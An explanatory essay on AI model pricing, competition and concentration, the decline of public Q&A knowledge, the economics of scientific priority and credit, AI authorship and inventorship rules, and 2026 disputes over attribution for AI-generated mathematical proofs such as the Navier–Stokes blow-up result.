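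These prices are for a fixed level of ability. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the most advanced models on the tests rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because the models were bigger and reasoned at greater length. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built an index from more than 21,000 posted prices and found that, adjusted for quality, prices fell by roughly half each year (0.73 log points). The price per completed task stopped falling, however, because newer models used more *tokens*, the small pieces of text by which companies bill. Customers can therefore get last year's ability for very little, but may pay as much as before if they always want the best.

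Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models threaten the leading AI companies less than people think, because those companies' own models are also getting cheaper at any given level of ability. But Gundlach and colleagues found that in November 2025 open-weight models offered the best value across much of the low and middle price range, while closed models offered the best value at the top. Several companies can host the same open-weight model, so none can charge much more than the cost of the chips. Customers then get the knowledge in the weights nearly free and pay for the chips, which are the rival part of the system.

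### Chips, users and unreleased models

Computing power is the easiest of the three to monopolise because a chip, unlike knowledge, can't be used by everyone at once. Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights, which take up more than a terabyte even at one byte each. Anyone may download it, but few people own a machine that can run it. Others can rent one if someone has chips to spare.

Training a leading language model is much more demanding. The computing required has grown 5-fold a year since 2020 and the cost 3.5-fold, according to Epoch AI's figures from November 2026. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI together. Epoch AI concludes that a company with a tenfold disadvantage in computing probably can't make it up through cleverness, copied methods and distillation combined, although a major new algorithm could change that.

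Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra (2025), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, explain why such costs could lead to a concentrated market. Training is a large fixed cost, so the company with the most customers has the lowest training cost per customer, and the same model can serve lawyers, programmers and doctors. They found fierce competition among the leading companies but worried that the market might *tip*, meaning that one company's lead would bring in customers and money that help it extend that lead. They also worried about companies that own several stages of production, such as a cloud provider that rents chips to AI developers and also competes with them. So far the market has not tipped to a single company. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, counts four substantive providers of closed models and many more providers of open ones.

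Private usage data could help an AI company keep its lead. When a customer corrects an answer or abandons a task, the company learns something about where its model fails. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed companies may pull ahead by training directly on such feedback. A company that publishes its model's weights for others to run may never see how people use the model.

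Companies can also keep their best models for themselves. Rivals can't distil a model they can't query, and its owner can still use it to speed up research on the next one. Arrow doubted that keeping an idea for private use would pay well, but this may be less true of an AI model that can do many kinds of work for its owner. Still, a company that holds back its best model gives up revenue it needs to pay for chips, while its competitors catch up.

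### The intellectual monopoly argument

Some economists think that owning knowledge now helps firms gain more of it. Ugo Pagano (2014), in *The Crisis of Intellectual Monopoly Capitalism*, argued that stronger intellectual property rights had turned knowledge that everyone could have used at once into private capital. New knowledge builds on old, so a firm that owns a lot of it is better placed to produce more, and firms without it run out of profitable investments. Cecilia Rikap (2021), in *Capitalism, Power and Innovation*, applied the argument to large technology companies. Universities and start-ups do much of the research in these companies' networks, but the companies take most of the profit because they have the data and can combine the results.

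AI methods leak quickly, which weakens any claim that these companies own the ideas. But Rikap's argument can still hold despite the leaks. If the best open model is always four months behind, each closed model keeps its advantage for only four months, but the leading companies as a group can go on charging for their lead indefinitely. They would lose that lead if they stopped spending on computing power. Competition between them also limits what any one of them can charge, which makes "monopoly" a strong word for the market in 2026.

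The philosopher Roberto Mangabeira Unger describes a different obstacle in *The Knowledge Economy*. He argues that the most innovative way of producing things exists in every sector, but only on the fringe, and excludes most workers and firms. He criticises economists who follow Romer for treating this economy as if it ran on ideas alone. Production has always used ideas, he says, but it also needs machines and ways for people to work together. This is a little unfair to Romer, whose equation for output includes rival inputs. But Unger is right that publishing an idea doesn't put it to use. A small manufacturer can download the same model as a large bank but have nobody who knows how to use it.

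### When questions move to private chats

AI may also reduce how much knowledge becomes public. When a programmer asks a question on an open forum, anyone can read the answer for years afterwards, and AI companies can train on it. If the programmer asks a chatbot instead, the answer may be just as good, but only the programmer and the company see it, so the knowledge goes into the second row of the table rather than the first.

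Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs (2024) studied the early stages of this in *Large Language Models Reduce Public Knowledge Sharing on Online Q&A Platforms*. They tracked activity on Stack Overflow, the main question-and-answer site for programmers, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They compared it with activity on similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and on mathematics forums, since ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics. Within six months, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to these sites. Both beginners and experienced users posted less, so the site was losing more than simple or repeated questions.

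That now looks like the beginning of a collapse. Stack Overflow's users posted more than 100,000 questions a month shortly before ChatGPT's release, but only a few thousand a month by the end of 2025. AI can't be the whole cause, because the number of questions had been falling slowly since the mid-2010s, and many newcomers found the site unfriendly. Anyone can still read the old answers, but users are adding fewer about newer tools and newly discovered faults. Programmers may now work those out in thousands of separate conversations with AI.

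Each programmer may be better off asking a chatbot, now that getting an answer takes so little effort, even if all of them would benefit from a public record. Some mathematicians similarly fear that their colleagues will stop sharing unfinished ideas. Large AI companies can make up for part of the loss with their own users' conversations, but a newcomer doesn't have these. Interconnected describes Chinese researchers who bought data from local vendors, found the quality poor, and gave up on it. The blog suggests that distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, is close to a necessity for some laboratories in that position. If people keep adding less to the public record, more of the companies trying to catch up may have to use distillation.

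## Why are discoverers paid in credit, and can a machine hold it?

Programmers who answered strangers' questions on Stack Overflow earned little from it except reputation, and scientists who publish are in a similar position. Once a result is in print, anyone can use it for free, so the discoverer can't charge for it. But the discoverer can still get credit, which leads to grants, promotions and prizes.

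David, in *From Keeping 'Nature's Secrets' to the Institutionalization of 'Open Science'*, dates open science to the late sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries, when it broke with an older ethos of secrecy. In the classic account of how it works, published in 1957, the sociologist Robert Merton argued that scientists give up every property right in a discovery except the right to recognition for having made it. That is why they fight so hard over priority, as Newton and Leibniz did over calculus. Merton attributed these fights to the institution of science, which prizes originality above almost everything else. He didn't think vanity could explain them, because modest scientists and bystanders with nothing to gain also joined in.

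### A reward for giving the result away

Arrow's dilemma is that free use of knowledge weakens the incentive to invent. Patents preserve the incentive by restricting use. Dasgupta and David (1994), in *Toward a new economics of science*, pointed out that priority, the credit for being first, can reward the discoverer without restricting anyone. Scientists get this recognition only for results they have made public, so they must share their knowledge to earn it.

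In *On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge*, Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996) explain why scientists are rewarded for results, and only for getting them first. A university can't see how hard a scientist is thinking, so a scientist paid for effort could slack off and claim to have worked hard. Other scientists can check a published result. Rewarding second place would be difficult because someone far behind could copy the winner's paper and claim to have been a day from finishing. In theory, then, whoever is first gets the whole reward. In *The Economic Logic of "Open Science"*, David (2003) contrasts this with mining, where a second ton of coal is worth about as much as the first. Another paper with the same finding adds little except reassurance that the original was right.

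Few people could live on the chance of winning such races. Most scientists therefore get a salary, often for teaching, plus rewards for being first. Because other scientists give the credit, researchers have a reason to choose problems whose answers their colleagues can use.

Seeking credit can conflict with seeking patents, as it did with the transistor. Physicists at Bell Laboratories made the first one in late December 1947. Two of them, Bardeen and Brattain, could establish their priority by publishing, but the company wanted to understand the device better before it applied for patents. Bell filed its first application in February 1948 and kept the discovery secret for about seven months, until just before the physicists' paper appeared. It had good reason to be careful, because perhaps twenty-five organisations could have built a transistor once they knew it was possible, according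 to an estimate that Barba Navaretti and colleagues quote.

### How much the runner-up loses

Scientists get credit for being first to finish a discovery, so they also have a reason to keep unfinished work to themselves. Structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules, are especially secretive. Their experiments are expensive, and a competitor who sees the results can easily imitate them. The economists Hill and Stein surveyed structural biologists for *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), and 80% said they rarely or never circulate their findings before a journal publishes them.

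This secrecy helped Hill and Stein measure what priority is worth. Journals require structural biologists to deposit each structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which hides the data until about the time the paper comes out, usually two to six months later. Sometimes two teams independently finish and deposit the same structure before either can see the other's. The team whose structure the archive releases first wins. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects. The winners were hard to predict, though not entirely random, and low-ranked teams sometimes beat high-ranked ones. Later differences between winners and losers should therefore mostly come from finishing second.

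The runners-up lost less than the theory suggests. Their papers were only 2.6% less likely to be published, though nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. They received 21% fewer citations, which gave them 44% of the two papers' combined total. Most of this gap came from differences in which journals published the papers. Among papers in the same journal, the runner-up's had only 4% fewer citations, so editors and reviewers seem to care much more about who was first than later citing scientists do.

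Credit may be split fairly evenly because the archive records when each team deposited its structure. The dates show that the losing team finished independently, which answers the objection that second prizes would let a loser copy the winner and claim to have done so. A second structure is also a useful check on the first. In a field with neither feature, such as pure mathematics, whoever comes second may get a smaller share of the credit.

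Losing a race can still hurt individual scientists for years. Those who lost received 20% fewer citations to their later work (34% fewer for novices) and were about 6% less likely to be depositing structures five years later. Teams beaten before they had deposited anything could adapt. They took 1.4 years longer to deposit than teams beaten at the end, and used the time to add structures and say more about what the protein does.

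Scientists greatly overestimate these risks. The 822 structural biologists in the survey put the chance of being beaten between submission and publication at 27%, while the archive's records suggest about 3%. They expected the loser to get 59% fewer citations, but the actual figure was 21%. Multiplying the chance of being beaten by the share of citations lost gives an average expected loss of about 16% of a paper's citations by the scientists' estimates, and 0.6% by the records. If fear of losing drives the racing, better information might reduce some of it without making anyone worse off.

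### Credit goes to those who already have some

In a 1968 paper, Merton described how well-known scientists get more credit than unknown ones for similar work. He called this the *Matthew effect*, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew that says those who already have will be given more. He relied heavily on the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, and later acknowledged that she should have been a co-author.

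The Matthew effect is hard to test for, because famous scientists may simply do better work. Races help, since both teams have solved the same structure. Hill and Stein found that when a high-reputation laboratory beat a relatively unknown one, it got 65% of the two papers' citations. When the unknown laboratory won, it got only 46%, so the better-known team was cited more even though it had lost.

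In these figures, coming first instead of second raised either kind of laboratory's share by 11 percentage points, while being the famous team instead of the obscure one raised it by 19, whether the team won or lost. Some of the advantage of fame may reflect real differences between the papers, such as clearer writing. Hill and Stein's explanation is that readers don't have time to judge every paper, so they use the authors' reputation as a guide. As a result, priority protects a newcomer less than Merton's idea of a property right would suggest.

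### What racing does to the work

Charles Darwin complained that attaching the first describer's name to a new species put "a premium on hasty and careless work". In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) tested whether competition for priority has this effect in structural biology. In their model, a scientist with a promising result can keep improving it or publish now in case someone else publishes first. Important problems attract the most competitors, so the model predicts that scientists will rush their work on those problems the most.

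Hill and Stein measured each structure's importance by predicting how often it would be cited, using facts known before anyone solved it, such as the type of protein and how many papers already discussed that protein. Scientists finished structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations more than two months sooner than those at the 10th, and the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. Quality means how well a structure fits the experimental data and how much detail the data show, so it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the paper.

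The important proteins might also have been harder to solve, which would lower the quality of their structures even without racing. To test this, Hill and Stein looked at groups with government funding to solve a wide variety of structures as a resource for others. These groups care less about priority, and only about 20% of their structures ever appear in a journal article, compared with more than 80% of everyone else's. If difficulty were the whole explanation, their important structures would show the same drop in quality, but the drop was smaller. Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with researchers in several fields, who expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks when the project seemed more competitive. Together, these results are good evidence that racing itself lowers quality.

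Later teams made up most of the lost quality, but usually had to do a whole new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that these repeat experiments, at $120,000 a structure, have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. In return, other scientists got the most important structures a couple of months earlier.

### Why journals refuse AI authors

When researchers began to list chatbots as co-authors, editors had to decide what authorship was for. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE, 2026), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, expanded its guidance on AI in January 2026. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* explains that a chatbot cannot be an author because it cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. People are therefore responsible for everything they submit, including the parts an AI system wrote. They must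 also describe, in both the cover letter and the paper, how they used AI.

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals in all fields, takes the same position, as do the World Association of Medical Editors and the JAMA Network. Some of COPE's reasons, reproduced in one journal's *Generative AI Policy*, are legal. An AI tool is not a legal entity, so it can't declare whether it has a conflict of interest or manage a licence agreement. Large publishers likewise want an author who can consent to publication and give contractual assurances about the work.

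These are good reasons for having a responsible person on every paper, but they explain authorship better than they explain credit. Newton can no longer correct an error or sign a contract, yet people still credit him with calculus. Someone has to answer for a claim when it is new and others are deciding whether to trust it, but that doesn't mean only those who can answer for a result may be recognised as its source.

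Dasgupta and David's account gives a different reason not to credit the machine. Credit is useful because it leads people to work on hard problems and publish what they find. A present-day AI system doesn't decide whether to publish its results, and there is no sign that recognition would make it try harder. The people who own and use the system make those decisions, so they are the ones credit can influence. It is still useful for readers to know that an AI helped produce a result, but that information can go in the description of methods instead of the authorship line.

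### Patents and the inventor's mind

US patent law treats whoever conceived an invention as its inventor. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for patents that named an AI system called DABUS as the sole inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the federal appeals court that handles patent cases ruled that only human beings can be inventors.

That left the question of when someone who invents with an AI system's help counts as the inventor. In February 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) borrowed the courts' test for joint inventors, under which each must have made a significant contribution. The office withdrew this approach in November 2025, reasoning that an AI system is not a person, so someone who works alone with one has no joint inventor. USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) returned to the traditional test of *conception*. The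 inventor must have had the complete invention in mind, not just a general goal or research plan, and clearly enough that someone with ordinary skill could make it without extensive research.

The USPTO compares AI systems to laboratory equipment and research databases. It says these systems may generate ideas but remain tools of the person who conceived the invention. This relaxed view of outside help has a precedent from 1853, when the Supreme Court held that Samuel Morse's rights in the telegraph were the same whether he had got his information from books or from talking to experts.

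Suppose, though, that a chemist asks an AI system for a molecule that blocks a certain enzyme, and the system supplies one that works. The chemist started with only a goal and can now describe the molecule exactly, but only because of the system's answer. The USPTO's guidance doesn't clearly settle whether this counts as conception. If it doesn't count, the invention has no inventor and nobody can validly patent it. The USPTO generally presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors, so the problem may not come up unless someone later challenges the patent. Garg and Chagoya Cortés (2026), in *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)*, call the change a significant policy shift with major implications for research teams.

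South Africa is the best-known exception to the human-only rule. In 2021 its patent office granted Thaler a patent that names DABUS as the inventor. The office checks only the paperwork, not whether an invention deserves protection, so the grant was hardly a considered judgment about machine inventors. Such a filing also has limited use in the United States. The USPTO normally lets applicants keep the date of an earlier foreign application, but not if that application names an AI system as the sole inventor. If it names both a person and an AI system, the US application must list only the person.

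### A picture without an author

Thaler also tested copyright law, with a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, the application said a machine had created the picture autonomously. Thaler listed the machine, called the Creativity Machine, as the only author and claimed only to own the copyright, so he wanted credit for the machine and property for himself as its owner.

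The US Copyright Office refused to register the picture, and an appeals court upheld the refusal in March 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. It reasoned that the Copyright Act assumes a human author throughout, for example by basing the length of protection on the author's lifetime. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, without comment, as Bomboy (2026) reported in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. Schneider (2026), in *The Final Word?*, says this ends Thaler's claims, at least for now.

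By refusing to hear the case, the Supreme Court left the appeals court's decision in place without endorsing its reasoning. The case also offers little guidance on how much artists who use AI must do themselves to get copyright, because Thaler claimed no part in making the picture. But under the decision, the owner of a purely machine-made picture can't use copyright to stop people from copying it.

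### Reasons to hide the machine's part

Editors and the patent office both give recognition only to those who can take on the duties that come with it. Editors require authors to be able to answer for their work and to deal with errors in it. The patent office requires inventors to have conceived the invention and to sign an oath or declaration.

A common objection is that such rules push people to hide what the machine did. Thaler was open about it and got neither the patents nor the copyright in the United States. A less candid applicant might well have got the copyright by claiming the picture as their own work. The chemist with the enzyme-blocking molecule has a similar reason to describe the AI system's answer as a mere suggestion, since an applicant who is honest about the machine's role can lose the whole right.

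Researchers who submit papers have less to lose by disclosing AI use, since they keep their authorship, but few do. *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026), a summary of two research letters, puts the rate at 3.3% to 5.7% of authors and says this is probably an underestimate. Authors submitting to the JAMA Network's journals most often disclosed using AI to correct or refine their language. ICMJE's *Editors' Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* warns editors that authors may not admit to using AI even when asked. Some authors may think help with grammar isn't worth mentioning, so a low disclosure rate doesn't prove that people are hiding something. But authors gain little by reporting AI use, and they may fear that reviewers will think less of the paper.

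Letting AI systems be authors probably wouldn't stop researchers from hiding their use of AI. A researcher who leaves ChatGPT out of the methods section for fear of looking lazy would have even more reason to leave it off the title page. Changing patent law could do more to remove the motive for hiding it, for instance by protecting a useful invention regardless of who or what conceived it. But that would bring back the question of whether the person who typed the request deserves a monopoly.

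### Blame without credit

Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2023) argued in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* that people who use AI may deserve full blame for its errors but little credit for its successes. A person normally has to put in some skill or effort to deserve credit for good work, but carelessness is enough to deserve blame for bad work. AI can take over much of the skill and effort, but the user is still responsible for taking care. A researcher who asks an AI system for a literature review has done little to earn praise if the result is excellent, but should have checked it if it cites papers that don't exist.

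Under journals' formal rules, a human author gets all the credit for a paper and all the responsibility for it, however much of it an AI system wrote. If Porsdam Mann and colleagues are right, journals are right to hold the author fully responsible but give the author too much credit. Psychologists have begun to test whether readers actually give AI users full blame but less credit.

An economist could reply that scientific credit has always rewarded results rather than effort. As Barba Navaretti and colleagues point out, a scientist who works on a problem for twenty years and fails may get sympathy but not admiration. Someone who solves it in a lucky afternoon gets priority. If the purpose of credit is to bring results into the open, a person who publishes a correct and important answer should get credit for it even if an AI system did most of the work. This is a reasonable defence of the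 incentive, but it doesn't show that the person deserves admiration. It also weakens as AI makes results easier to produce, because people then need less encouragement to produce them.

The duty to check, which makes the user blameworthy, can also take enough skill to deserve credit. Nobody earns praise for confirming that a cited paper exists, but finding the flaw in a long and plausible argument may take years of training. Someone who does that deserves credit for it, even if the idea came from a machine. The gap between the blame and the credit a user can deserve is therefore largest where checking is easy, and shrinks as checking gets harder. But readers often can't tell how much checking a user did, because a correct paper looks the same whether its author spent a month testing the AI system's answer or just pasted it in.

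## Who was credited when AI systems proved open problems in mathematics?

Mathematicians can do part of their proof-checking with *Lean*, a program that tests whether a formally written proof is valid. A proof that passes is valid whoever or whatever wrote it. When AI systems began to solve famous open problems in 2026, Lean could often settle quickly whether a proof was right, but mathematicians found it much harder to agree on whose ideas the proofs contained.

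### Rules written in Leiden

In September 2025, about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and others met in Leiden, the Netherlands, to discuss machines in mathematical research. A smaller group then spent eight months drafting the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026). They published it on 2 June with the International Mathematical Union's endorsement.

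Like the medical editors, the group ties credit to responsibility. A result has specific authors, who get recognition for it and answer for its mistakes. The group thought AI models threatened this because they learn from published mathematics and often return answers without citing the work they combine. It says credit should stay with people, and anyone who publishes with AI's help is responsible for the citations as well as the proof. They should actively look for the sources that made the result possible, and say in the paper if they can't trace them. The group also objected to companies announcing results in press releases and blog posts, sometimes without a paper, because such announcements tend to emphasise the machine's role and understate earlier human work.

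These rules work best on people who need jobs, grants and space in journals. A company that publishes mathematics to promote a product needs none of these, and the group admitted that mathematicians have no recognised role in corporate decisions.

### Ten results in August

At the start of August, OpenAI released a paper of nearly 250 pages with ten results from Astra, a language model it was still developing. OpenAI put the total cost of the model's output at $2,000. Its press release said that no one had made progress on the main result of any of the problems for at least a decade. But Howlett (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that two of the most exciting results used recent ideas without proper credit.

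One of the proofs improves the best estimate of how tightly balls can fit together in 1,000 or more dimensions. It depends on an argument from a 2016 paper by Steven Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator, but OpenAI presented the argument as its own in its paper. Miller accused the company of deliberately ignoring earlier work and said this pointed to research misconduct.

The other result concerns *groups*, which are sets of mathematical objects that combine in an organised way. A group is *sofic* if simpler groups can approximate it closely in a particular sense. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is sofic, and Astra proved that at least one isn't. The proof's key step combined ideas from papers from 2016 and 2019, both co-written by Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology. Thom called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Francesco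 Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, pointed out that the two earlier papers showed people had not been stuck. Fournier-Facio thought that OpenAI's own mathematicians had done their best to credit these ideas in their paper, and blamed the company's publicity for the false impression. OpenAI later corrected the press release.

Miller's complaint is more serious because it concerns the proof as well as the advertising. It shows that a citation was missing, but not that anyone left it out on purpose. A model's weights don't record which paper each idea came from, so a model can produce a known argument and be unable to report reliably whether it recalled the argument or worked it out. Someone has to search for the sources separately after the proof is written.

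Thom and a colleague had also spent months working on related problems in ChatGPT, according to Notebookcheck, a technology news site. Thom asked OpenAI whether those conversations had become training data and whether the system could access them while it worked on the proof. By Thom's account, OpenAI replied with a single line saying that this hadn't happened. Thom later decided that the answer covered only direct access, and called it dishonest. Outsiders can compare Astra's proof with Miller's paper, but they can't check what went into OpenAI's training data.

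### Where the Navier–Stokes approach came from

The largest dispute began in September over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call *blow-up*. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

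For a fluid of constant density, the main equation is

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

where u is the fluid's velocity, p is its pressure, ν measures its viscosity (how strongly it resists flowing) and f is a force from outside. A mathematician can win the prize by proving that a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth, or by finding a single case of blow-up. The case of blow-up may include an outside force, provided that the force is smooth.

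Most experts left f out, assuming that it made no difference to whether a fluid blows up. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, spent several years studying what they could do with it, an approach that Scientific American calls "forcing". A rearrangement of the equation shows why f is useful. For any flow of constant density, even one that blows up, the force needed to produce it is

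f = ∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u + ∇p − νΔu

Usually this force also becomes infinite, which doesn't count as a solution. The hard part is designing a flow in which the terms on the right grow without limit but cancel so precisely that f stays smooth.

The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, and Levent Alpöge, of the AI company Anthropic, took up this approach together about a year before the dispute. They used several AI models, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Progress was slow until 15 August, when they proved that a smooth force can make the Euler equations blow up. The Euler equations are the Navier–Stokes equations with zero viscosity (ν = 0).

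They released this and two related results on 7 September. In an accompanying statement, Buckmaster credited the basic ideas to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa and wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics. Quanta Magazine reported that Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, also called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

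### Eighty-eight hours

OpenAI published a proof of blow-up for the full Navier–Stokes equations the next day. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company says it heard rumours on 1 September that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. It had been training a powerful new model since 28 August, so it set teams of AI agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. For Navier–Stokes, it asked some groups of agents to try to prove that fluids stay smooth and others to look for blow-up.

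The agents also tried easier problems. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents proved that the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They used Codex to share each group's most useful findings with the others. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents had started, a group of roughly 10,000 had a proof. It describes a vortex, driven by a smooth force, that spirals inwards and stretches as it speeds up. Another model took 17 more hours to write the proof formally and check it in Lean.

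OpenAI executives put the cost in the millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). A rumour that somebody else has succeeded can justify spending that much, even if it contains no mathematics. Suppose an attempt costs $5 million and a company thinks a proof would be worth $100 million to it. If the chance of success is 2%, the attempt is worth only $2 million on average, so the company shouldn't try. If the rumour raises the chance to 20%, the attempt is worth $20 million. The rumour behind this race was partly wrong. OpenAI believed that Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved Navier–Stokes, and learned only after finishing its own proof that they had solved Euler.

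On the published record, Buckmaster and Alpöge have priority for blow-up in the Euler equations with a smooth force, and OpenAI accepts this. OpenAI's system was first to settle the unforced Euler question and the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the Millennium Prize. The main text of its announcement doesn't name Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa, although Quanta found that both teams had relied heavily on their work.

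### Two accounts of the same calls

After completing its proof, OpenAI contacted Alpöge and Buckmaster, hoping to coordinate the announcements, but the talks went badly. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* (2026) compares Buckmaster's account with that of Sébastien Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher who led the talks. No independent party had checked either account.

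| Point in dispute | Buckmaster's account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Human input | Bubeck claimed "very little human input", which turned out to be untrue | The team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and couldn't contribute meaningfully to the mathematics |
| Alpöge's authorship | Bubeck said twice that he wanted Alpöge removed | Bubeck never asked for this on the pair's own work, but thought an Anthropic employee shouldn't be an author of OpenAI's proof |
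| Going public | Bubeck asked why Buckmaster would ruin his career, which was a threat | Bubeck apologised for the wording, and says he meant to ask why anyone would risk a career over unfounded accusations |
| The pair's drafts | The pair had put their drafts into Codex; Buckmaster doesn't know whether OpenAI used them and accuses nobody of doing so | Neither staff nor agents saw the work before its release, but OpenAI can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models |

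Part of the disagreement about human input may be over what counts as input. OpenAI's staff may have supplied no ideas about fluids, but the company says they chose the problems, moved agents between them and passed findings from group to group. A person who directed a laboratory this way would expect some credit for the results.

An anonymous Belgian mathematician distinguished three cases in *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026). If OpenAI had used the pair's confidential drafts, that would be a serious breach. If it had only heard that a particular strategy was promising, the complaint would be about fairness, since few rivals could put thousands of agents on the same strategy at once. If it had reached a similar method independently, it would have done nothing wrong. The writer thought the public evidence couldn't show which had happened.

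Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed that the company tried the problem because of the rumours, so the race wasn't a coincidence. But the rumours may not have mentioned a force. OpenAI says that it tried every version of the problem, as a team without inside knowledge would. Its agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, where they could have found Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers without Buckmaster's drafts. If OpenAI released the agents' logs, outsiders might be able to see how the agents came to use a force.

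OpenAI also tried to give away some of the credit. In his first message to Alpöge, Bubeck said that all the academic accolades would go to Alpöge and Buckmaster. According to Altman, the company offered to let them announce first, to suggest that they should receive the prize, and to make Buckmaster lead author of a rewritten Navier–Stokes proof. Buckmaster declined. The offers may well have been sincere, but a company can't transfer credit the way it can transfer money. Buckmaster and Alpöge hadn't found this proof, so Buckmaster could have earned credit only for explaining it.

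The proof listed "OPENAI" as its only author. The Belgian mathematician objected that this makes it impossible to tell who or what supplied the strategy, the intermediate steps and the final argument. Listing only the company also doesn't fit the Leiden group's principle that a result should have specific authors who answer for it.

### The medallists' declaration and its critics

On 11 September, 25 Fields Medal winners published a protest, which one of them, Terence Tao, posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). More than 7,200 people signed it within five days. Tao's support was notable because he had been optimistic about AI for years and had recently appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*).

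The medallists mainly argue that AI companies solve problems to show what their models can do, whereas mathematicians solve them to understand something. They also complain that companies often rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to identify the new ideas or cite the old ones, and that this raises "severe attribution and plagiarism questions". After such an announcement, mathematicians have to work out what is new in the proof and connect it to the rest of the subject. By then the company has already received the publicity, and this remaining work has traditionally earned much less credit. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof, we need to better celebrate*, proposes giving good explanations academic credit similar to that for new proofs.

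Timothy Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, agreed that mathematics faced a crisis but didn't sign the letter. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) objects to the claim that solving problems is only a means to understanding. Some mathematicians see it that way, while others mainly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps them do so. Gowers counts himself among the second kind and didn't want to tell them that their temperament was wrong. He disclosed that he has contacts at OpenAI and early access to some of its models, but has never taken payment from it. His argument doesn't address the complaint about citations, because mathematicians of either kind can want credit for their ideas.

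Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, was less sympathetic. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Nguyen accepts that AI disrupts a system that gives prizes and prestige to whoever first solves a difficult problem, but points out that technology has often made valuable skills obsolete. Finding a ship's longitude was once a great scientific challenge, and nobody regrets that satellites now do it. This is a fair reply to people who want problem-solving to keep its old prestige, but it doesn't address Miller's request for a citation for an argument that OpenAI's proof relies on.

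In the second response, the postdoctoral researcher M. Levent Doğan redirected the criticism to mathematicians. Doğan argued that it was odd to blame machines for producing results efficiently when universities had spent decades rewarding people for the number of papers they published.

András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, defended fast discovery in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). If AI could find a cure for cancer in a few weeks, few people would agree to wait so that researchers could enjoy the search. Juhász thinks that anyone who wants to keep AI away from certain mathematical problems should likewise explain how the public would benefit. He also doubts that mathematics was ever as open as some of OpenAI's critics suggested. Taking an idea from a conversation is an old offence, and some people commit it unknowingly when they forget the conversation and later "rediscover"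 the idea. Juhász didn't excuse OpenAI's alleged conduct, but argued that people should consider competition separately from attribution and confidentiality.

That separation is sen­sible, since a company may race for a theorem and still owe its rivals honest citations.

The public benefit also depends on how long the solution would otherwise have taken. A solution that arrives decades early is worth much more than one that arrives a month before another team's. Nobody knows how long Buckmaster and Alpöge would have needed to get from Euler to Navier–Stokes.

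### New rules and 372 more results

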